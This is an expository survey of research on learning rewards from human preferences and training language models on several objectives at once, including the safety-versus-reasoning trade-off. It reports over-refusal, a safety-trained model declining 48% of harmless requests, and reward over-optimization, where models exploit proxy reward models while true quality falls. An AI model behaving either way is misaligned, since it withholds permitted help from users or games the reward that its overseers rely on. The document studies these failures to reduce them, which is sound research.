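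Raters can disagree because they want different things, and developers usually pool their labels without recording who gave each one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that no algorithm can reliably learn from such labels to rank responses by their average reward across people.

Pooled comparisons between two responses, A and B, can fail to show which one has the higher average score across raters. Suppose three-quarters of raters choose A over B 66% of the time, and the other quarter choose A only 2% of the time. A then wins exactly half of all comparisons. By the Bradley–Terry formula, A's score is 0.66 points above B's for the first group and 3.89 points below it for the second, so A is 0.48 points worse on average. If we swap A and B in the description of both groups, A still wins half of all comparisons but is 0.48 points better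 on average. Even a billion pooled labels can't distinguish these two populations.

The general proof starts from any population and any ranking of the responses. It keeps a fraction 1/γ of the people, where γ is now any number above 1, multiplies their rewards by γ, and replaces everyone else with people who are indifferent between all responses. The average reward stays the same, because (1/γ) × γr = r. But as γ grows, nearly every label comes from someone who chooses at random, so the labels become almost indistinguishable from coin flips. An algorithm that could find the right ranking from a fixed number of labels would have to find it from these labels too, whichever ranking was right. With two responses, it would have to put A first more than half the time and B first more than half the time on the same data, which is impossible.

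Preference training on pooled labels learns a different ranking. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

The Borda ranking tends to favor responses that few people mind over responses that some people love. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third swap the values for long and short, and the last third value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, but the medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, so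 it comes first in the Borda ranking.

The Borda ranking also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. Using estimated preferences for 1,519 survey questions, Shirali and colleagues found that changing the mix of alternatives could change the ranking for 20% of questions and the top answer for 9%, even if no one's opinion changed. Adding near-copies of an answer has the same effect, according to Halpern and colleagues, so a reward model's scores can depend on how many paraphrases of it the developer sampled.

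Information about the raters helps a developer recover the average ranking. With two labels from each person, the developer can estimate how much people differ and approximately correct for it. With a label from every type of person on every pair, the developer can recover the ranking in full. Shirali and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on pooled labels agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on labels that all three types agreed on reached 93.9%. The loss from pooling was small here, but the impossibility proof shows that it can be far larger. Shirali and colleagues also acknowledge that whether to aim for the average reward is a social and policy question. Developers who are content with the Borda ranking can learn it from pooled labels, but they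 should choose the mix of alternatives deliberately.

### Reward models that differ only in their random seed

A developer can detect some underspecification by repeating training with a different random seed, the number that sets a network's initial weights and other random choices. If the copies behave differently, the data did not determine the behavior.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested 50 copies of an image classifier in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test barely predicted its score on the pixelated images.

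Eisenstein and colleagues ran a similar test on reward models. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds. They turned each one into a reward model five times, again varying only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. On new pairs like those in training, the 25 were almost equally accurate. The largest models, for example, averaged 69.2% accuracy on chatbot helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

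The reward models disagreed much more about which response was best. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. Reinforcement learning against one reward model increased the disagreement, especially with a weak penalty for moving away from the base model. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more with each other, so pretraining partly determined the scores that the labels left undetermined.

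Averaging the scores of several reward models helps if they make different mistakes. Summaries of Reddit posts chosen by the average of five reward models with different pretraining seeds beat the unoptimized model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those chosen by a single reward model. A larger reward model judged which summary was better.

But comparing seeds detects only some of the underspecification, because reward models trained with different seeds can agree on a property that the feedback doesn't determine. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses had a list format, so the labels gave little reason to reward lists. Yet after reinforcement learning with the average of the five reward models, about half of the responses had that format. The same happened when three of the five were each used alone. *Theoretical Limits of Language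 Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reduces the errors of reward models that are right on average but can't remove errors that they share.

### Intended and unintended features

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured which features of a response a reward model had learned to reward. They used 160,800 labeled pairs that Anthropic had collected to make models helpful and harmless. They compared two open-source reward models, one trained on these pairs along with other data and an earlier one trained only on the other data. GPT-4 Turbo marked each response for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the intended ones, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, were what the researchers call "spoiler" features. They then estimated how many points each feature adds to the score, using the formula

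score = constant for the prompt + Σ β_f × (1 if feature f is present, otherwise 0) + error.

Training on the pairs changed the value of harmlessness from −0.85 points to +2.09, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The value of eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. So the labels strengthened an intended feature and weakened an unintended one without removing it. (Raters may have wanted some eloquence, so not all of the 0.81 is necessarily a mistake.)

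In 26% of pairs, the trained reward model still gave the higher score to the response that the rater had rejected. These included 8% of all pairs that the earlier reward model had scored correctly. Some of the labels may have been wrong. Where GPT-4 Turbo detected a difference in the intended features, its choice matched the rater's on 86% of the pairs that both reward models scored correctly, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong.

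GPT-4 Turbo's yes-or-no marks for helpfulness and harmlessness showed no difference on 73% of the pairs. These marks were crude and could have missed small differences. But if they were roughly right, most of the labels carried little information about the two properties the dataset was supposed to teach, and a reward model trained on those labels would partly learn whatever else guided the raters.

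To see whether unintended features affected the scores, Revel and colleagues had another model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone while preserving their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features tested, only positive tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds that a correct ranking became wrong rose by 13% when the preferred response became less positive and by 12% when the rejected response became more positive. These effects are small, but reinforcement learning can amplify them by searching for responses that score well.

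### What optimization does to omitted properties

A reward that omits a property can leave that property unchanged or make it much worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a case where it gets worse. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world and always want more of each, but the attributes all draw on limited resources. The system's reward includes only J of these attributes, with J < L.

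If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could raise the reward by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase a rewarded one, so the state wouldn't be final.

In their example, a website recommends content, and its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The reward includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, and no amount can fall below zero. Suppose the amounts start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and the system shifts resources evenly from the last two to the first two.

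| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout, while the true value rises to 20 and then falls below where it started. A designer who checked the results only during the first half would conclude that the reward was working.

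The loss in this example is limited because no amount can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can become arbitrarily large under two further conditions. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and the feasible states that reach any given level of value must form a closed and bounded set. The second condition roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. It holds, for example, if costs and values simply add up, each extra unit has at least some minimum cost, and its value relative to its cost shrinks toward zero.

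Language models meet these assumptions only in part. Accuracy, warmth and a list of side effects can all take up space that a short response needs for other things, but a polite tone takes up hardly any. Developers also usually stop training well before the reward reaches its maximum. When selection is limited, the bell-curve model used for breeding predicts a milder effect. Choosing the best of 100 responses raises the reward by 2.5 standard deviations on average, so an omitted property that has a correlation of −0.3 with the reward falls by an average of 0.75 standard deviations, and an uncorrelated one stays the same on average.

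The designer can also avoid the loss by changing the reward while the system runs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if the designer always rewards the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources, the system wastes nothing, and it changes slowly enough for the designer to react. In the example, the designer would reward revenue and engagement until all four amounts reached 5, then stop. Developers who collect new preference labels in stages do something similar, as long as the raters notice the properties that have declined.

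### Reward over-optimization

The same rise and fall occurs in experiments with language models, where researchers call it reward over-optimization. They usually study it by simulation, because asking people to judge every stage of training would be expensive. A large "gold" reward model labels pairs of responses in place of people. The researchers train a smaller proxy reward model on those labels and then train a language model to maximize the proxy's score.

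In early experiments of this kind, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gold score could start to fall while the proxy's score kept rising, and that larger proxies gave better results. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, saw the same pattern with a 1.4-billion-parameter language model and a proxy of the same size. Over-optimization was worse when they flipped 25% of the labels.

The gold score can fall only if its relationship to the proxy's score changes as the model moves away from its base. If the two scores followed bell curves with a fixed positive correlation, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy's but never fall, so random error in the proxy doesn't by itself explain the fall. Underspecification allows the relationship to change because the labels cover responses close to the base model's and provide little information about those far from it.

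Miao and colleagues tried to prevent the fall by making the proxy compress each response before scoring it and penalizing information in the compressed version that didn't help predict the label. With this change, both scores kept rising. In a test on real preference data, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's responses to those from ordinary training 54.5% of the time, preferred the ordinary ones 12% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. Compression favors simpler interpretations of the labels, which were evidently closer to the right ones here, but it can't add information about what people want.

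Eisenstein and colleagues also found over-optimization with labels from real people. As reinforcement learning continued, the score from a larger reward model sometimes fell while the training objective improved, most often when training used a single reward model. Evaluation with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the preference labels, showed more over-optimization than evaluation with the larger reward model, which had. An evaluator trained on the same labels can have the same gaps as the reward model it is supposed to check.

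### Whether the base model's defaults fill the gaps

Developers arguably don't need to specify everything, because a model keeps the base model's behavior wherever the feedback neither rewards nor penalizes a change. The exact solution to the KL-penalized objective supports this, because two responses with the same score keep the relative probabilities they had under the base model. A property that neither affects the score nor correlates with anything that does therefore stays as common as it was in the base model.

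Some indirect evidence suggests that these defaults are often acceptable. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models mostly kept their refusals and general knowledge, and Anthropic's largest models became generally harmless after training on a single broad principle. But the warm models made more factual errors. Each of these experiments measured only a few properties, so they can't show how often a developer can rely on the defaults.

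The reply also depends on the reward model giving equal scores, which raters' indifference doesn't guarantee. Suppose raters don't care about lists and the base model uses them in 8% of its responses. In the exact solution, a gap of 2.44β points in favor of lists raises that to 50%, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. With β at 0.1, the gap is 0.24 points, which means the reward model predicts that raters would choose the list 56% of the time. The reward model's seed or pretraining could easily produce a gap this small.

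To keep the default, the developer may therefore need to teach the reward model that raters are indifferent to lists, using labels on pairs that differ only in whether they use one. It takes roughly 270 labels to be 95% confident that raters' true preference is within six points of an even split. Checking the 17 unintended features in the SEAL study one at a time would take about 4,600 labels.

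## Conflicts between objectives trained together

Even when feedback fully specifies every property a developer wants, training can fail to produce them all, because training for one property may damage another. In Ibrahim and colleagues' models, for example, training for warmth reduced accuracy. Such interference has at least four sources, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

### Four sources of interference

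Two goals conflict on a prompt when no response can satisfy both. For example, a response can't be brief and also list all 80 side effects of a drug. More labels or a better algorithm can't resolve this conflict, so the developer has to decide which goal to prioritize on that prompt. The same two goals may be compatible on most other prompts.

Labels for two compatible goals can still conflict. Suppose response A is accurate but cold, and response B is warm but wrong. A label for accuracy favors A, and a label for warmth favors B. A third response could be both accurate and warm, so the conflict comes from the pair the developer happened to sample.

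Interference can also arise inside the network, because one set of weights produces all of a model's behavior. The gradient of a score lists how fast the score rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights in that direction. In a model with only two weights, the gradient might be (2, 0) for safety and (−1, 2) for reasoning. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives the inner product, −2. Because it is negative, a small step along either gradient lowers the other score.

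A step of 0.01 along the safety gradient changes the weights by (0.02, 0), which raises safety by 0.04 and lowers reasoning by 0.02. If the developer adds the two gradients, the step becomes 0.01 × (1, 2), which raises safety by 0.02 and reasoning by 0.03. Both improve, but by less than the 0.04 and 0.05 they would gain if each were trained alone. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a small step along the safety gradient changes reasoning by the step size times the inner product of the two gradients.

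The fourth source is that GRPO adds rewards together before rescaling them, which can erase differences between them. *GDPO* gives an example in which two responses can each earn one point for each of two properties. If one response has a single property and the other has neither, GRPO converts their totals to 0.71 and −0.71. It produces the same numbers if the first response has both properties, so that response gets no extra reinforcement for the additional property. Rescaling each reward before adding them gives 1.41 and −1.41 when the first response has both.

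Separate rescaling doesn't recover everything, though. If every response in a group has exactly one of the two properties, the two rescaled rewards are equal and opposite, so they cancel and the model learns nothing from the group. (*GDPO* lists such a group among the cases that its method handles, but with equal weights the sum is zero.)

Whether a property rises or falls in one small step depends on its covariance with the total reward. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive this from a step that multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηs), where s is the total reward and η is a small number. If E stands for the average over the model's responses, the average of any one reward r becomes approximately

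(E[r] + ηE[rs]) / (1 + ηE[s]) ≈ E[r] + η(E[rs] − E[r]E[s]).

The last bracket is the covariance of r and s. A breeder's index can worsen one of its own traits for the same reason.

Suppose half of a model's answers are full and 60% of those are right, while the other half are brief and 30% of those are right. Accuracy has a variance of about 0.25, and its covariance with brevity is −0.075. If the two rewards have equal weight, the covariance of accuracy with their sum is about 0.17, so accuracy rises. It falls only if the developer weights brevity more than 3.3 times as heavily as accuracy.

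### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Helpfulness and harmlessness were the first pair of objectives researchers studied closely in language models. They conflict when a user asks for something dangerous, because detailed instructions would help the user but could cause harm, while a refusal harms nobody but is no help. In 2022, Anthropic trained an assistant on human preferences about both, using the labeled dialogues that Revel and colleagues later examined. Training on preferences can also damage abilities it was not meant to change. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

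Newer datasets label each objective separately, which makes disagreements visible. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of choosing which labels to collect. Each label recorded which of two responses was better on one objective, and each method could collect 1,800 labels. Reward models provided the labels in place of human raters. The paper's own method estimates how much each possible label would change the model and avoids labels similar to those it already has for that objective.

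With helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives and labels chosen at random, Qwen3.5-9B reached a reward of 9.4 on average and 5.4 on the weaker objective. Two methods that chose pairs without considering the objective did worse, reaching only 1.6 and 2.0 on the weaker objective, because they improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness. The new method improved both objectives, reaching 10.7 on average and 6.7 on the weaker one.

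The objectives favored different responses on 50–60% of the pairs that this method selected from the helpfulness and harmlessness data, and on 58–80% of those it selected from a dataset with five objectives. When Vu and colleagues excluded such pairs and used the budget for others, the average reward fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset, though often only slightly.

Pairs of responses on which two objectives disagree are useful because a model can't match both objectives at once. Suppose the labels for one objective would favor response A over response B 80% of the time, and the labels for the other would favor it 30% of the time. The model has a single preference between A and B, so it must be at least 25 percentage points away from one of these figures, and training on that objective's labels will change it. Once a model agrees with every objective on a pair, further labels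 on that pair barely change the model.

The same reward models supplied the labels and scored the results, so some of the gain could reflect their quirks. As a separate check, GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses with the original model's. The new method had the highest win rate in six of the nine settings.

### Adding objectives to the same data

The most direct test of how many properties a given amount of feedback can specify would add objectives one at a time while keeping the prompts and the total number of labels fixed. Such experiments are rare. The closest ones compare training on two or three objectives with training on fewer, using the same prompts, but they usually add feedback with each objective.

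Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness, first separately and then together. Automatic rules computed all three rewards.

| Rewards used in training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 53.5% |
| Clarity only | 13.4% |
| Conciseness only | 0% |
| All three, equally weighted | 35.9% |

Accuracy began at about 2%, so training on all three rewards achieved roughly two-thirds of the gain from training on accuracy alone. The 1/√k division predicts a similar figure, 58%, for three independent objectives, but it doesn't explain the timing. A smaller share of the selection pressure would have slowed the rise from the start, yet early in training, accuracy was 47% with three rewards and 51% with one. Most of the gap opened later, when accuracy fell from its peak as the responses grew shorter.

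The conciseness reward probably caused much of this decline. A response earned it by being shorter than the average of all earlier responses in training, so the threshold kept falling. By the end, the average response was under 120 tokens, which leaves little room to solve a competition problem. The reward had made correctness conflict with brevity, even though a correct answer doesn't need padding.

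Interference also varied greatly between models. Lu and Jiang tested ten methods of combining objectives, nine established and one their own, on three small models, for 30 runs. By their definition, 19 runs showed interference, and 18 of those were on the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives under the same training procedure. The number of objectives is therefore not enough by itself to predict the loss.

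Neither opposing gradients nor the covariance rule fully explains these results. Interference appeared even where the gradients did not strongly conflict. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 50% to 36%, even though it had a negative covariance with the total reward on fewer than 1% of prompts. The covariance rule covers only one small step from the current model, and training a real network on one prompt also changes its answers to others.

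Coding provides a cleaner comparison of two objectives with three. *GDPO* trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 24,000 problems, rewarding it for passing tests and for staying within a length limit. It then repeated the training with a third reward for code that ran without errors. These are the averages over its four test sets:

| Training | Tests passed | Responses over the limit | Programs with errors |
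|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| GRPO, two rewards | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| GRPO, three rewards | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Separate rescaling, two rewards | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| Separate rescaling, three rewards | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

Adding the third reward cut errors by about a third without consistently lowering the share of tests passed, which fell by 1.5 points under separate rescaling and rose by 1 point under GRPO. But a program that crashes also fails its tests, so the new objective overlapped heavily with an old one. The amount of feedback also increased, because the set of problems stayed the same while each response received an additional check.

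Researchers can also answer this question by removing objectives. Sun and colleagues trained reasoning models with four safety rewards, and GPT-4o graded each one using guidelines written for the prompt. The rewards covered recognizing the danger while reasoning, avoiding malicious content, keeping the reasoning consistent with the answer, and giving useful advice. This is close to training on a short rubric. In training a 7-billion-parameter model, they removed the first three rewards one at a time.

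| Rewards | Safe answers on StrongReject | Score for safe reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 99.6% | 78.0 | 93.1% |
| No reward for recognizing danger | 93.7% | 52.1 | 92.2% |
| No reward for avoiding malicious content | 78.2% | 46.1 | 90.6% |
| No reward for consistency | 92.8% | 47.9 | 91.8% |

Each of these rewards improved every measure in the table, so adding a fourth did not weaken the effect of the other three. The rewards all describe the same kind of response, a refusal that gives sound reasons, and rubric items often overlap in a similar way. Training on 20 rubric items with this much overlap would provide little evidence about training for 20 independent properties.

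Unrelated or opposed objectives are a harder test. *FIRM* (2025) added conciseness to helpfulness and harmlessness in a system where several participants train a model without pooling their data. Its method improved all three, while a competing algorithm collapsed toward a trivial solution. The outcome for the same three objectives therefore depended on the algorithm.

Vu and colleagues fixed the number of labels at 1,800 for two, four and five objectives. An even split would give each objective 900 labels when there are two objectives and 360 when there are five. But the dataset and reward models also changed with the number of objectives, so comparing the scores doesn't isolate the effect of adding an objective. With five objectives, all four ways of choosing labels gave Qwen3.5-9B an average reward between 69.4 and 69.6, so the choice of labels made almost no difference.

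The five-objective dataset could support a better experiment. A developer could use the same pairs and a total of 1,800 labels each time, dividing the labels among one objective, then two, and so on up to five, while measuring all five throughout. Repeating this with the objectives added in different orders would help separate the effect of their number from the effect of an especially difficult objective.

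### Reasoning lost to safety training

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can make it worse at mathematics and science, even though solving an equation correctly doesn't conflict with any safety goal. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in s1.1-32B, an existing model trained to reason at length. They trained it further with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. One version of the data used the same short line of reasoning before each refusal, while the other, SafeChain, used long reasoning written by another model.

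| Stage | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than before it learned to reason at length. SafeChain preserved about 70% of the gain in reasoning but removed only half of the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues say the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety second.

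Later work shows that much of the loss is avoidable. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the safety examples did damage because their style was unfamiliar to the model. Before training, they had the model restate each example in its own words, and they kept the original text when the rewrite was too long or commented on the task. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, which started with a reasoning accuracy of 57.8%.

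| Safety data | Accuracy with original wording | Accuracy with the model's wording | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusals | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% |

Safety hardly changed for R1-ACT and STAR-1. For the short refusals, the average share of safe responses fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. The original short refusals probably also taught the model to stop thinking early, an unwanted habit that the rewriting may have removed. Training on the rewritten data still lowered reasoning accuracy by 9 to 16 points, so unfamiliar wording doesn't fully explain the loss.

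Xie, Huang and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, and they suggest that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. If so, most of the change caused by training on 1,000 examples was unrelated to what the developer wanted to specify.

Training on safety and reasoning together can avoid nearly all of the measured loss in general ability. Sun and colleagues mixed harmful prompts with mathematics, coding and general problems, and adjusted the safety gradient whenever it opposed the reasoning gradient. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average safety rose from 44% to 93% while general ability fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. General ability rose slightly in the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models. The method also worked on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

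These scores do not capture a conflict that appears on other prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 48% of harmless requests in three tests of overcaution, compared with 5% for the model before training. When Sun and colleagues added harmless requests that looked dangerous to the training data, the rate fell to 22%, but safety on two of the tests fell from 99% to 96%. A model can refuse to give a poison recipe and still explain how to kill a computer process, but the first round of feedback did not specify where one kind of request ends and the other begins.

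### What survives later training

Training that has nothing to do with safety can also make a model less safe. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the original model gave harmless answers to 83% of harmful questions. Three groups of researchers had each turned that model into a reasoning model using different data, and the resulting models gave harmless answers to 40%, 49% and 71% of the questions. The more a model improved on a graduate-level science test, the more safety it lost, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

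None of these models received safety examples during the reasoning stage. The stage was not meant to reduce safety, but nothing in it rewarded preserving safety, and the new task used the same weights that produced refusals. Any other property a developer specifies could weaken in the same way if a later stage of training ignores it.

Restoring the lost property takes little computing time. Five passes through 1,000 safety examples took 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end processors. The bigger drawback was the damage to reasoning, which then needed repair. A developer who trains properties one after another can repeatedly damage one while restoring another.

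Mixing old and new examples interrupts the loop. When Sun and colleagues left the reasoning problems out of their mixture, mathematics accuracy fell from 93.1% to 90.6% and coding from 33.7% to 30.1%, without any consistent gain in safety. The number of old examples required depends on how many properties need their own. If 20 independent properties each needed 1,000 examples, every later stage of training would have to include 20,000 to preserve them. If ten examples were enough for each property, as they were for learning to refuse, the total would be 200. The experiments don't measure how this total grows, and examples that are enough to teach a property may not be enough to preserve it during long training on something else.

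The developer also has to test all 20 properties after each stage, because a property can decline without affecting the new reward. With 500 test prompts per property, that is 10,000 responses to evaluate per stage.

### What each remedy changes

Remedies for interference can add information about what the developer wants, shift effort from one objective to another, or remove an avoidable conflict.

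| Remedy | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Changing the weights in a sum | Reallocates |
| Rescaling each reward separately | Preserves information that the sum would lose, and reallocates |
| Constraints | Reallocate, and add the developer's priorities or limits |
| Adjusting opposed gradients | Reallocates, and avoids some needless conflict |
| Rewriting examples in the model's own style | Avoids needless conflict |
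| Labels on missing prompts or objectives | Add information |
| Merging separately trained models | Avoids conflict during training, then reallocates |
| Conditioning on weights | Postpones the allocation to the time of use |

Changing weights can improve a declining objective but make another worse. Lu and Jiang built a controller that raises an objective's weight when its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. At the highest target they tried, accuracy's share of the total weight rose to 74%. Final accuracy rose from 36% to 44%, while the conciseness score fell from 0.96 to 0.86. In another task, the controller failed to stop summaries from shrinking from 44 tokens to about four.

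Weights also have less influence than a developer might expect when one objective is much easier than another. In a mathematics experiment in *GDPO*, halving the weight on the length limit barely changed how often a model exceeded it on competition problems, because the limit was easy to meet at either weight. The model began to write clearly longer solutions only when the developers cut the weight to a quarter.

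The developers got better results there with a constraint that gave the length reward only to correct answers, so a short wrong answer received no reward. With separate rescaling, accuracy on the competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of responses over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The new rule specified that brevity has no value without correctness, which the two original rewards did not. In Lu and Jiang's experiments, a Lagrangian method, which is a constraint that adjusts weights automatically, also had higher final accuracy than equal weights, at 44%, but its responses were several times longer.

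Adjusting gradients protects one objective from another. In the two-weight example, the safety gradient (2, 0) opposes the reasoning gradient (−1, 2). Sun and colleagues replace it with the closest direction that does no harm to reasoning, which is

(2, 0) + (2/5) × (−1, 2) = (1.6, 0.8).

Adding the reasoning gradient gives (0.6, 2.8). A step of 0.01 now raises reasoning by 0.05, the same as training on reasoning alone, and safety by 0.012. The plain sum raised them by 0.03 and 0.02, so the adjustment increases the gain in reasoning and reduces the gain in safety.

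The protection is exact only for infinitely small steps, and it covers only the problems used to calculate the reasoning gradient. Sun and colleagues also prefer reasoning problems whose gradients conflict least with safety, so the abilities most at risk may get the least protection. In their tests, removing these measures lowered accuracy modestly, by 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) applies a related adjustment directly to several sets of preference labels, without reward models. It proves that training converges to a point where no small change in the weights would improve every objective at once. That point depends on the importance the user assigned to each objective.

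Merging avoids opposed gradients by training a separate copy of the model for each objective and then averaging the copies' weights. The developer can choose the proportions after training, but must train and store one model per objective. Averaging a helpful model with a harmless one is not guaranteed to produce a model that is fairly good at both. According to the survey, Lin and colleagues found that merging was the best of several ways to limit the abilities lost to RLHF, though a slight loss remained.

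Conditioning trains a single model to read the desired weights in its prompt, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. In practice, the model may respond in much the same way whatever weights it reads. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, address this by maximizing

I(Y; V | X) + Σ vⱼ I(Y; Fⱼ | X, V),

where X is the prompt, V is the list of requested weights vⱼ, Y is the response and Fⱼ is the feedback on objective j. The first term measures how much a response reveals about the weights that someone requested. To increase it, training lowers the probability of each response under a different, randomly chosen set of weights. The second term corresponds to ordinary preference training on each objective, in proportion to its weight.

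The mutual information in the first term measures how well the model follows the requested weights, which is different from specification information. It would be just as high if the reward model for harmlessness were badly wrong. The new information comes from the person who sets the weights each time. Choosing a point between two objectives takes one number, and choosing a point among 20 would take 19.

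Xie, Ban and colleagues compared their method with merging and two other forms of conditioning. They trained Alpaca-7B on 8,000 examples labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness, then varied the requested weights. On one measure, the area of reward combinations that a method could match or beat, their method scored 2.70, compared with 1.54 for the better of the other two conditioning methods and 1.19 for merging. Their method's rewards also varied less under any one set of weights.

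They then trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 of Anthropic's dialogues and tested it with two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, and with three, adding humor. Their method scored 1.98 with two objectives, against 1.68 for the best alternative, and 5.84 with three, against 3.12. Merging gave the steadiest rewards with three objectives but covered a much smaller range. The two-objective scores measure an area and the three-objective scores measure a volume, so they can't be compared with each other, and the experiment doesn't show how much helpfulness or harmlessness the model gave up to become funnier.

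## How many dimensions preferences and trained behavior have

A developer needs fewer labels to specify 20 properties if the properties tend to occur together. How many fewer depends on the effective dimension of people's preferences and of models' behavior, which is the number of separate directions needed to account for most of the variation. Several studies report that this number is small, and some writers conclude that values must be easy to learn.

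*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that human values are learnable only because evolution made motivation depend on a few variables, so that small genetic changes could adjust behavior. Suppose n numbers describe everything a person might care about. The brain would compress them into a much smaller set of k numbers, and only those would drive behavior, so an observer would have much less to learn. The compression would also lose detail, which might explain why people's values often look inconsistent. The essay mistakes a sufficient number of demonstrations, 20 billion, for a necessary one, but its claim about dimensions could still be true.

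One reader objected that a brain with simple built-in rewards can still learn complicated values from complicated experience, just as a network with a simple training objective can learn complicated things from its data.

The essay proposes a test. Researchers would ask people to make value-related comparisons and see how well the answers predict further choices. According to the essay, accuracy should level off after somewhere between k log k and k² comparisons, or about 150 if values have ten dimensions. (For k = 10, those expressions give 23 and 100, so the figure of 150 assumes an extra constant.)

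An error rate that leveled off near 150 comparisons would be only weak evidence that preferences have ten dimensions. If choices depend on a weighted sum of k features and people never make mistakes, the error rate eventually becomes proportional to k divided by the number of comparisons. That curve bends gradually, so it has no clear point where it levels off. If people do make mistakes, reaching the same error rate takes more comparisons. A person with ten strong concerns and 990 weak ones could produce almost the same curve as a person with only ten, because the weak concerns would rarely decide a choice.

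### Principal components

Most of the evidence comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on.

The number of components depends heavily on how much variation they have to cover. Suppose people rate responses on ten attributes, and every pair of attributes has a correlation of 0.5. The first component accounts for 55% of the variation and each of the other nine for 5%. One component is therefore enough to cover half of the variation, but it takes six to cover 80% and nine to cover 95%.

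Describing judgments on even a narrow subject can take more than ten dimensions. *Who Owns That?* (2026) analyzed judgments about who owns something in various scenarios. It took 18 components to cover 80% of the variation in 108 sets of human answers, and 14 to cover 80% in 120 sets of answers from language models. Some of the human components may reflect only inconsistent answers.

The bottleneck essay cites a PCA of preference data as support. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, used 550,000 pairs of responses labeled by people and GPT models. They passed each response through a reward model and recorded the 2,048 or 4,096 numbers it computes just before the final score. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's numbers from the preferred response's to get a difference z. Each principal component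 of these differences can serve as a separate scoring rule.

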